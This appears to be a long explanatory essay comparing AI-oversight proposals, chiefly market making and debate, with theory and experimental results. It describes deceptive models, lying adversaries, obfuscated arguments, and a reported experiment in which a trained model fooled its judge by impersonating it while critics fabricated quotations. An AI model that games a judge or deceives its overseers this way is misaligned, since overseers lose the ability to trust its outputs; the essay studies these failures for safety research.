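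When Hugh reflected alone, he could hold a stable view of the forest because he never thought to ask about dams. Here a prediction counts as stable only if Adv has searched for something that would change it and failed. A prediction that passes this test is closer to the verdict Hugh would reach after hearing every relevant argument.

### Why a stable price should mean something

The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market, in which M is the market maker and Adv is a trader. Suppose a $1 contract on "yes" costs *p* dollars and one on "no" costs 1 − *p*. The trader has a budget of *b* dollars, too small to affect the price, and can change the probability of the event itself from *p* to *q*.

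If *q* is higher than *p*, she buys *b*/*p* contracts on "yes". Each is worth *q* dollars on average, so her expected profit is *b*(*q*/*p* − 1). If *q* is lower, she buys "no" and expects to make *b*((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) − 1).

Suppose a trader has $100 and the price is 50 cents. If she can raise the probability to 80%, she buys 200 "yes" contracts, which are worth $160 on average, and expects to make $60. If she can lower it to 20%, she buys 200 "no" contracts and expects the same profit. A price that stays at 50 cents with such traders in the market suggests that none of them can move the probability.

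If the event is Hugh's conclusion and the traders' actions are arguments, a stable price estimates what Hugh would believe after hearing all the arguments, without anyone having to make most of them. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium.

Adv's reward differs from the trader's profit. At a price of 90 cents, a trader with $100 makes about $11 by raising the probability to 100% and $100 by lowering it to 80%. Adv earns 0.1 for either change. Under both reward schemes, an argument with no effect earns nothing, so the same prices are stable. But the trader has more reason than Adv to look for objections to claims that seem nearly certain.

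The predictions can also stabilize for bad reasons. A reader called Ofer, in a comment on the proposal, imagined a first argument that pushes Hugh to an extreme view and persuades him to stop reading. Nothing Adv writes afterwards can change his answer, so the predictions settle at once. Hugh might also read everything and still believe a false argument because he finds no reply to it convincing.

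Another commenter asked about questions that take longer to settle than any in the training set. An educated person in 1690 might have wondered whether liberal democracy was a good idea, and people are still arguing about it. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, M would learn to predict what Hugh thinks at that point, which might depend mostly on his background and temperament. Hubinger intended training to continue until the predictions settled. But if every training question settles within 20 rounds, a model that predicts Hugh's view after 30 rounds gets the same scores as one that predicts where he would eventually settle. The two could give different answers about liberal democracy. Hubinger said M's behaviour on such a question would depend on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows.

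### Open questions and cross-examination

A system that only gives probabilities of "yes" is of limited use to someone deciding what to do with ten million dollars. In the general version, M assigns a probability to every text Hugh might write as his final answer, which a language model can do one word at a time. M's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the answer Hugh writes.

Adv's reward becomes the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of M's new probabilities from its old ones. This is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each possible answer's new probability divided by its old one. It measures how poorly the old prediction forecast the new one. With only two possible answers, raising one from 50% to 99% gives Adv a reward of about 0.64, while raising it from 1% to 50% gives about 1.61. The absolute difference would have given 0.49 in both cases. The general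 version therefore gives Adv more reason to argue for answers that M had almost ruled out.

Adv can also earn rewards by lying, at least until M learns to expect it. Hubinger proposes storing with each argument a copy of Adv from when it wrote the argument. In the next round, Adv can question the copy or examine its internal workings. Suppose Adv invents the dam, and M's prediction drops from 60% to 15%. The next argument can show that the copy contradicts itself when questioned about the dam. M's prediction then returns to 60%, and Adv earns as much for exposing the lie as it did for telling it. Once M learns that lies get exposed, it stops reacting to them, so lying earns nothing.

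This works for lies that questioning or inspection can reveal, but a true, one-sided account of the forest contains nothing for the copy to contradict. Adv would have to supply the missing facts, and Hugh would have to understand why they matter.

### Buying the truth from a liar

Hubinger found that his method resembled an older idea in Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*. A buyer has a question with two possible answers, and a seller has a lot of evidence about it. He can check that each piece of evidence is real, but he can't tell what she is leaving out, and she can probably make a case for either answer by choosing what to show. Grace's solution is for the buyer to pay the seller every time he changes his mind before a deadline.

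Suppose Hugh leans slightly against buying the forest. The seller has four facts in favour and three against, and each is just strong enough to reverse his view. If she shows them alternately, starting with one in favour, he changes his mind seven times and ends in favour, the view that the seven facts together support. If she stops after six, he ends up with the wrong answer and she misses a payment. In general, if Hugh is wrong just before the deadline, she can earn one more payment by showing him everything she has left.

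The seller has to trust Hugh too, since Hugh could listen to the evidence and never admit that it changed his mind. Grace suggests that he commit to acting on his official view if the period ends without further evidence. If the question doesn't affect any decision, he can commit to a bet on it. She thinks the scheme works even for questions about what ought to be done, because the seller only needs to know what changes Hugh's mind and doesn't have to share his values.

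Christiano considered the idea and, by Hubinger's account, rejected it as untenable because a seller who plans ahead would divide her information into arbitrarily small pieces. When the reward depends on the size of each change, as Adv's does, dividing the information increases the total reward only if some pieces raise the prediction and others lower it. Six upward steps from 50% to 80% earn the same 0.3 as a single step.

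Suppose all the seller's evidence, shown at once, would typically move a good prediction by 10 percentage points. If she divides it into 100 similar pieces and the predictor can't tell which way the next one will point, each piece typically moves the prediction by one point. The moves partly cancel, so the prediction still ends up about 10 points from where it started, but she is paid for about 100 points of movement. In general, dividing the evidence into *N* pieces multiplies her earnings by about √*N*, and Hugh has to read them all.

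### Only the current step

Hubinger addresses this by requiring Adv to be myopic, so that it considers only its reward for the current round. A myopic Adv gains nothing by saving evidence for later, so it should put everything that pushes the prediction one way into a single argument, then do the same in the next round for whatever pushes the prediction back.

Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage of the method. AI developers worry about *deceptive* models, which behave well in training so that people will deploy them, then pursue other aims. A model that ignores the future has no reason to do this. Hubinger argues that debate also needs some myopia, since a debater that tries to do well in other debates could behave deceptively in this one. But a debater has to plan its next few speeches, so an inspector would need to find out whether its planning stops at the end of the debate,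 whereas Adv shouldn't plan beyond the current argument. Hubinger expects it to be easier to detect whether a model plans ahead than to find out how far.

The difference may be less clear in practice, because a single step for Adv is a whole argument. Writing a persuasive argument takes planning, since the opening has to set up what follows. The inspector would still have to distinguish planning within an argument from planning for the next one.

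To enforce myopia, Hubinger would have Hugh estimate, with M's help, the probability that each model is planning ahead, and add it to that model's loss. Hubinger hopes this check will improve as M improves. But because Hugh relies on M to help inspect M, a deceptive M could mislead him about itself. M also needs to be myopic in another respect, because if its predictions can influence what Hugh concludes, it could learn to make self-fulfilling ones.

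### The coins

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the training would settle on the truth. In the discussion of the proposal, he gave an example in which Hugh has to say how many of a large number of tossed coins landed heads. M and Adv can see all the coins, but Hugh can look at only one at a time. He counts the heads he has seen and adds half the number of coins he hasn't seen.

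If Adv shows Hugh a head, his estimate rises by 0.5, because a coin he had counted as half a head now counts as one. A tail lowers it by 0.5. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 520 of them heads, and ten rounds. Hugh's final answer will be between 495 and 505. If Adv shows him coins at random, M's best first prediction is 500.2, although M can see all 520 heads. Each coin then moves M's prediction by about 0.5, and Adv earns a reward in every round.

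If M could always predict Hugh's final answer, Adv would earn nothing. Shah argued that training would therefore push Adv to be unpredictable. Even if there were few enough coins for Adv to show Hugh all of them, Shah suspected that Adv would sometimes show none, so that M couldn't be sure what Hugh would see.

Hubinger replied that an Adv that behaved this way wouldn't be myopic in his sense, because it would be choosing its behaviour partly for the effect on what M learns to predict. A properly myopic Adv takes M as it is and picks whatever argument changes its prediction most. Shah asked how anyone would train such a model. Hubinger suggested combining a training algorithm that rewards nothing else with the inspections described above, and said it was unknown whether this would work. Shah thought this step would fail. He guessed that M would not come to report the truth about the coins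 even with unlimited data. He said he might write a program to test this, but neither of them reported a result in that discussion.

A case with one coin and one round suggests that Hubinger's kind of myopia, in which Adv ignores the future and takes M's prediction as given, isn't enough to make M report the truth. Suppose the coin landed heads, so Hugh will answer 1 if Adv shows it to him and 0.5 if it doesn't. If M predicts 1, showing the coin earns Adv nothing, while staying silent earns 0.5, because Hugh's answer then differs from the prediction by 0.5. If M predicts 0.5, staying silent earns nothing and showing the coin earns 0.5. In the only equilibrium, Adv shows the coin half the time and M predicts 0.75 instead of 1.

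More rounds make M's first prediction much more accurate in this case. With two rounds, the prediction is 0.875 at equilibrium, and each further round halves the remaining error. With ten rounds, it would be within 0.0005 of the truth, provided that training reaches the equilibrium instead of cycling around it.

More rounds don't solve the 1,000-coin case unless Hugh has time to look at most of the coins. Shah considered this a general weakness of the method, because M can only predict what Hugh would conclude from the arguments he has time to read. Shah expected debate to do better, since a judge can choose between two claims without working out the whole answer. Hubinger proposed to address the weakness by letting Adv cite M's predictions on other questions as evidence, but those predictions could then support each other in a circle.

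### Trials with language models

The idea has attracted little further work. The AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* is a stub that lists three posts, including Hubinger's. The first program based on the idea seems to be Cameron Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), in which freely available language models acted as M and Adv. Holmes had not yet implemented the training and said the work fell short of evaluating the method.

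The largest experiment, in *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), used the same language model in both roles and gave it instructions instead of training it. As market maker, the model judged a claim, explained its reasoning and gave a probability. As trader, it wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible. The market maker then judged the claim again after seeing the trader's arguments. They repeated this until the market maker had made ten judgments or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

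They tested 16 models from three families on five sets of two-choice questions. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples consists of everyday dilemmas from online advice forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge and reasoning. The other two sets, from the ETHICS collection, cover commonsense morality and justice. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the first judgment to the last, in percentage points.

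| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Gho and colleagues give an average of −1.0 for the GPT models on justice, but this seems to omit the smallest model. The average for all five models is −0.3.

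Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in 22. The largest gain was 20 points, for a mid-sized Qwen model on the justice set. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the larger models, got slightly worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues found that mid-sized models tended to gain most, and suggested that the smallest couldn't make good use of the arguments while the largest had less room to improve. They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, though debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point.

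These results provide little evidence about whether Hubinger's method recovers a careful verdict, because no person or other assessor settled the market. The market maker gave its own opinion again after reading criticism, rather than predicting anyone's final opinion, and Gho and colleagues compared this with the benchmark's answers. The trader received no reward and learned nothing from one question to the next, so the experiment didn't test the incentives either. It mostly shows that language models often answer better after reading arguments against their first answer. Even that is uncertain, because a model asked to reconsider several times without a trader might have improved as well.

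The stability test was also loose. It would count probabilities of 42%, 55% and 60% as settled, although the first favours the opposite answer from the other two. Because one model played both roles, the trader probably shared many of the market maker's misconceptions. Gho and colleagues assumed good faith from both participants and didn't test the method against a deceptive trader.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of the full method, with both models learning from rewards and a person giving the final verdicts. That person would have to spend many hours reading carefully. Hubinger thought that ordinary methods for training language models would probably be adequate, and said experiments could be highly valuable.

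### Paying for improvement instead of movement

Adv earns as much for misleading Hugh as for correcting him. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) analyses a different payment rule, which it presents as a generalisation of market making. Several copies of an AI model, all with the same knowledge, take turns offering Hugh information. After each piece, someone records what Hugh would do if he had to decide then. When no copy has anything worth adding, Hugh uses all the information to estimate how much each piece improved his decision. The copy that supplied the piece receives that amount minus the cost of the information.

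They illustrate the problem with a forecast. Hugh gives some event a 10% chance. The AI knows a striking fact that would raise this to 40%, and a qualification that would then lower it to 20%. If Hugh rewards the AI for each piece of information according to how useful it seems at the time, the AI does better by mentioning the fact and withholding the qualification. In Hubinger's method, before M learns to expect the qualification, Adv earns 0.30 for the fact and then 0.20 for the qualification.

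With the new rule, Hugh judges both moves from his final position of 20%. Suppose he uses another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Moving from 10% to 40% made his forecast slightly worse, so the fact on its own earns −0.05. The qualification earns 0.09. The first copy does best by offering both together, which earns 0.04 and leaves nothing for the next copy to correct.

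Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that this holds generally at equilibrium. The first copy considers the information it could offer that no later copy can profitably add to, and picks whichever looks most valuable to Hugh. The later copies stay silent. The number of turns must be unlimited because a fixed group of copies could collude to increase their total pay, but not if another copy might always come along and expose them.

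The rule can still fail when the truth takes a lot of resources to defend. In their counterexample, Hugh starts out preferring the worse of two options, and choosing the better one would gain him 1 unit. An argument that uses few resources shows that the other option is better. A second argument, which also uses few, appears to refute the first, and the only reply to it uses 100 units. No copy will give up 100 units for a gain of 1, so the second argument would go unanswered. The first copy can foresee this, so it never makes its case, and Hugh keeps the worse option.

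Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but they haven't proved it. Even if they do, the guarantee wouldn't help Hugh much when the defence is long. For instance, someone could raise a doubt about the forest's ownership in one sentence, and answering it might take a month in the land registry.

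## Debate before a judge

In market making, a single arguer supplies everything that might change Hugh's mind, and Hugh has to work out what to conclude from it. In debate, he hears two arguers and has the easier task of judging which one won.

### One path through the tree

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, Alice and Bob can be two copies of the same AI model. The model trains by *self-play*, which programs used to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go. The copies debate each other, the winner gets a reward, and the model gradually learns to do whatever wins. Each copy chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, users can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer.

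Suppose Alice says Hugh should buy the forest and Bob says he shouldn't. Bob has time for one objection and Alice for one reply. The table gives the chance that Hugh would side with Alice after each exchange.

| Bob's objection | Alice's best reply | Hugh sides with Alice | Her next-best reply | Hugh sides with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planned dam will flood the land | The government cancelled it last year | 80% | It would flood only a tenth of the land | 50% |
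| The price is too high | The plot next door sold for more | 90% | Prices are rising | 60% |
| Somebody else claims the land | The registry names the seller as owner | 70% | The other claim is very old | 40% |

Bob expects Alice to give her best reply, so he raises the rival claim to the land, and she cites the registry. Hugh hears only these two statements, but he can also infer something about the dam and the price, because Bob would have objected to either one if that had served him better. With ten options at each of six turns, there would be a million possible debates, and Hugh would still hear only one.

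Irving and colleagues say that the reason for an answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, but that a single path through it is good evidence about the rest if strong opponents chose the path. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play Go can guess that the winner is the better player without understanding the moves. But if Bob has never heard of the rival claim, Hugh can't infer anything from Bob's silence about it.

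The rules of debate are stricter than those of ordinary conversation. In the vacation debate, Bob answers Alice's "Alaska" with "Bali". If she replies "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges will find this unnatural. For example, if Bob makes a moving point and a weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

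These rules suit arguments in which every step has to hold, but many of Hugh's decisions don't rest on such arguments. Suppose he has six mild doubts about the forest that would stop him together but not individually. If the debate follows one line of argument, it ends with one mild doubt, and Alice wins. Debate therefore reaches the verdict Hugh would give after hearing everything only if that verdict depends on a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. They add that this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. In its *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Anthropic described a version in which the judge evaluates the whole exchange instead of a single point of contention. Anthropic expected this version to be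 less brittle, but to require enormous resources to resolve some questions.

### What the complexity result covers

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such programs can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent can give the program a solution to check, the program can also handle the class NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. If two agents debate before the program, with more turns for longer questions, it can handle every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it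 needs an exponential amount of time.

Their example is counting the prime numbers in an enormous range. The same method works for the thousand-coin example, where market making failed. Suppose Alice says, correctly, that there are 520 heads, and Bob says 505. They can keep halving the disputed coins, as Christiano's experts did with North America's trees, and after ten divisions they disagree about a single coin. Hugh looks at that coin and checks that the figures at each step added up.

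The theorem supports only limited conclusions about human judges. It assumes that the designer can choose a judging program to fit the problem and that both debaters play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". They take these arguments to suggest that a judge above some threshold of ability could supervise much more capable debaters, but they leave open whether people are above it. Their proposal as a whole also assumes that people judge the small final questions well.

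*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest debater does only slightly more work than solving the problem would take, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The result applies to problems whose solutions people could verify "by extremely extensive human reflection", which is close to Hugh's careful verdict. However, the honest debater must be able to write out the entire argument that such reflection would check. For the forest, that could mean a complete written case covering every survey and registry entry.

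### Two positions or all of them

Hubinger argued that a debate covers only the two positions its debaters take, whereas the market in *AI safety via market making* covers every position Hugh might reach. Shah replied that a judge can compare arguments more easily than reach the right conclusion from them.

The coin example supports Shah. Hugh never has to form his own estimate during the debate, and he needs only one coin to recognise that 520 is a better answer than 505. But he has to accept many figures simply because nobody disputed them, which causes other problems.

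Hubinger's point holds for any single debate. If Alice says 400 and Bob says 505, Hugh can learn at most which of them argued better. Training reduces this limitation, because a copy of the model that says 505 will lose to a copy that says 520, and only the true answer is safe against every opponent. If training finds this equilibrium, the model's opening answer has in effect beaten all its rivals. But if neither copy ever thinks of the best answer, or if somebody else assigns the positions, as in most experiments, debate can give Hugh only the better of the two answers he hears.

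### Human debaters and physics puzzles

Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A team at OpenAI tested this claim in the second half of 2019 with people as debaters. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how they came to use questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Success meant matching a known answer, although a judge who studied the physics long enough would presumably reach the same one.

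The first debates were free exchanges of short messages, and they didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could usually avoid giving a definite answer. For example, when an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied, the opponent asked what "varying" meant and raised a new question. Dishonest debaters also did well when they set the terms of the discussion first, because they could divide up the problem in a misleading way and then make a series of true statements that led to the wrong answer.

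Barnes and colleagues responded with a more formal structure. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and objects to parts of the other's argument. Each may concede an objection or challenge it. The next round deals with one challenged objection, and the judge's decision about the final round settles the entire debate.

Such short claims were often ambiguous, and dishonest debaters later adopted whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues introduced *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question earlier copies of the opponent, as Adv can in Hubinger's method. Because the copies can't communicate, a dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent something definite to attack, or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters had to approximate this, for instance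 by playing in teams of two. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, and Barnes and colleagues thought it also helped in practice.

### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports a more serious problem, which is that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*. They had no solution and thought the problem might be an important limit on debate.

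Suppose, for example, that a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Bob can run a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, so he knows at least one of her claims is false. But no publicly known method finds the factors quickly, so he can only guess which interval to dispute. He will almost certainly guess wrong, and Alice will win, even though she doesn't know where the factors are either.

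With the coins, Bob always knew which half to dispute. Here the judge could run the quick test herself, but a long argument about economics or land law may have no such test. If she accepts every argument in which nobody can show her a flaw, dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments, but if she rejects every argument too large to check, honest debaters will lose with sound ones.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, allow Bob to doubt an argument without saying where the error is. In their protocol, Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*:

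1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small payment that tends to be larger the more probability he gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few sub-claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together. These imply a new probability for the original question. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
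4. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat the process with higher stakes. In the last round, a person's judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose her conclusion requires ten sub-claims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither of them can tell which. Bob says that one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and her conclusion no chance. Alice could pick a sub-claim and say that 90% is too low. Ignoring the size of the stakes, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 because the sub-claim is true, and a 10% chance of losing 0.9 because it is false. She gains nothing on average, so Bob has rejected her argument without finding the error.

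The same tactic also works against an honest prover. Even if all ten sub-claims are true, Bob can spread his doubt over them and deny the conclusion. Alice may then lose up to 1, and she can win back only 0.1 by picking a sub-claim and showing that it is true. She needs stakes ten times as high in the next round to recover her loss.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by the *stability* of an argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance, however the errors are related. The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be right has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

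Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of the published studies. The majority is at risk only if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. A 25% doubt about each favourable study could therefore overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

If an honest prover's argument is stable and she can answer all its sub-claims, she can provably expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the argument. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can provably limit any prover's average earnings to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. A prover who wants to earn as much as possible therefore has to answer correctly.

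The margins may be too small to be practical. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5, the honest prover's guaranteed payment is 1/4,096, when up to 1 is at stake in the last round. Bob's error must be smaller than this, and in the proof the computation he needs grows with the inverse square of the error he can allow. Each extra level of depth therefore multiplies his computation by at least 16. Each extra sub-claim per round multiplies it by about eight, so even ten sub-claims would require a very large amount of computation. These are worst-case bounds, and a trained model might need much less.

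Stability is also a restriction, because Alice may lose with a correct argument for buying the forest if it depends on a long chain of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe kind of mistake, since the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. The first version of their paper contained an error in the main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision uses the probability of each sub-claim on its own. Throughout, a correct answer means the one that follows from human judgments about the smallest parts of the argument. This is a version of the careful verdict, assembled from many more judgments than Hugh could ever make.

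### Experiments with hidden information

Experiments have mostly tested whether a judge who hears a debate picks the answer the experimenters already know to be right, rather than the answer the judge would reach after careful thought. These answers could differ, and how much they are likely to differ depends on the task.

Irving and colleagues ran the earliest test, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and it recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. Accuracy was 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit at the start.

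Later researchers replaced the image with a long text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate reading-comprehension questions before judges who could not see the passage. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. The known answer here is probably close to the judges' careful verdict, because they would usually have found it themselves if they had read the passage. The debaters could also easily help the judges by quoting from it.

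Zachary Kenton and co-authors then tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). The judges in these tasks could see everything the debaters saw but were less capable. Their position is closer to Hugh's, since he can look up any fact about the forest but lacks the time to understand them all. Debate's advantage over a lone adviser was smaller here, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

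Part of debate's advantage over a lone adviser in early comparisons may also have come from judges believing the adviser too readily. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the adviser about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael repeated the comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using a better-calibrated judge and debaters trained by self-play. The training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, again measured against known answers to reading questions.

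### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. One AI model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, and its score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver for three of the five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two.

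Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely noting that the debaters disagreed. This explanation is plausible but not established, since only five pairs of models were tested. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further replies made no measurable difference. The results therefore support giving the judge a good critic, but offer little evidence that long lines of argument bring a judge closer to the truth.

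Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, and a judge that does well with untrained debaters may do badly once the debaters learn what persuades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model without an answer key as the judge. In one version, the model received a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. In the other, a second copy of the model wrote a short critique and received a higher reward the less the judge believed the solution.

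Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge accepted more and more of them while fewer were correct. With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed close to that level. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

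The judge scored about 67% when it tried to solve such problems alone, so the training produced some correct answers that the judge might never have found by itself. Kenton and colleagues measured success by the answer key rather than by what the judge would have concluded with more time. In mathematics, a competent judge's conclusion should match the key. They warn that the results might not carry over to questions of value, which have nothing as definite as an answer key.

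The critics were not honest either. In early trials without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critics invented quotations from the solutions they were criticising. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, though the solver then began to use capital letters and accusations. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they stopped doing so because their reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. In Irving and colleagues' game, both debaters may give the same answer, whereas these critics earned nothing by agreeing. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

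### Human judges with beliefs of their own

Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 human judges. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and made sure about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about their topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended a true statement and another defended a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words.

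Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who judged a debate alone, and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among those who questioned a single AI adviser. The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but each group had only about a hundred people, so chance could easily explain the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores. The 57.6% is also far below the 90% the OpenAI team wanted. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%. AI judges gave mixed results. Without implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

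Carro and colleagues counted a judge as right if she chose the true statement. Most people could probably have found out which statement was true with a few hours of reading, so it would usually have been their careful verdict too. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the relevant groups. Hugh could therefore audit only the debates that leave him unsure, though about a quarter of his confident verdicts might still be wrong.

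In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories and named the culprit. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for example by using jargon, adding length or including a logical fallacy. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The changes moved judgments toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. This result would matter even if the stories had no official solutions. If a change of style moves Hugh toward whichever side uses it, it can't be moving him toward the verdict he would reach after careful thought in both cases.

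Parts of the experiment's design probably make debate look weaker than it is. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the fallacy or asked what the jargon meant. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. But their debaters had not been trained to win, and trained debaters could find more effective tricks than the four they tried.

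Researchers have studied questions about what is best much less than questions about what is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions to which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer, and gave the judge a character, such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This could help Hugh if the models' beliefs are better than his, but it could also draw him toward their values. The experimenters couldn't calculate the judge's accuracy, but they could have compared a judge's verdict after a short debate with the same person's verdict after hours of study. None of these experiments made that comparison, which is the one that matters for most of Hugh's grants.

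## Using the mechanism's own outputs as evidence

An arguer who wants to convince Hugh quickly has a good reason to cite the mechanism's own outputs. If a market puts a 98% probability on the seller owning the forest, Alice can quote the price instead of consulting the land registry. Judy similarly uses the odds from a side bet to settle part of an argument. Such citations can save Hugh a lot of work, but they also allow a mechanism's answers to support one another without any outside evidence.

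### Adding a long list

Shah and Hubinger discussed the saving using an example in which Hugh has to sum *N* numbers but can add only two at a time. Suppose *N* is 1,024.

In debate, Alice and Bob can keep halving the disputed part of the list, as they did with the coins. Hugh checks one addition per round, and after ten rounds they reach a single number, which he can read. In plain market making, no opponent can catch a false figure, so Hugh has no reason to believe what Adv tells him about half the list, and Adv has to take him through all 1,023 additions.

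Hubinger replied that one addition would be enough if Adv could cite M's predictions on other questions. Hugh would listen to only two kinds of argument:

1. The sum of a list with one number is that number.
2. The sum of a longer list is *z*, because M predicts *x* for the first half and *y* for the second half, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

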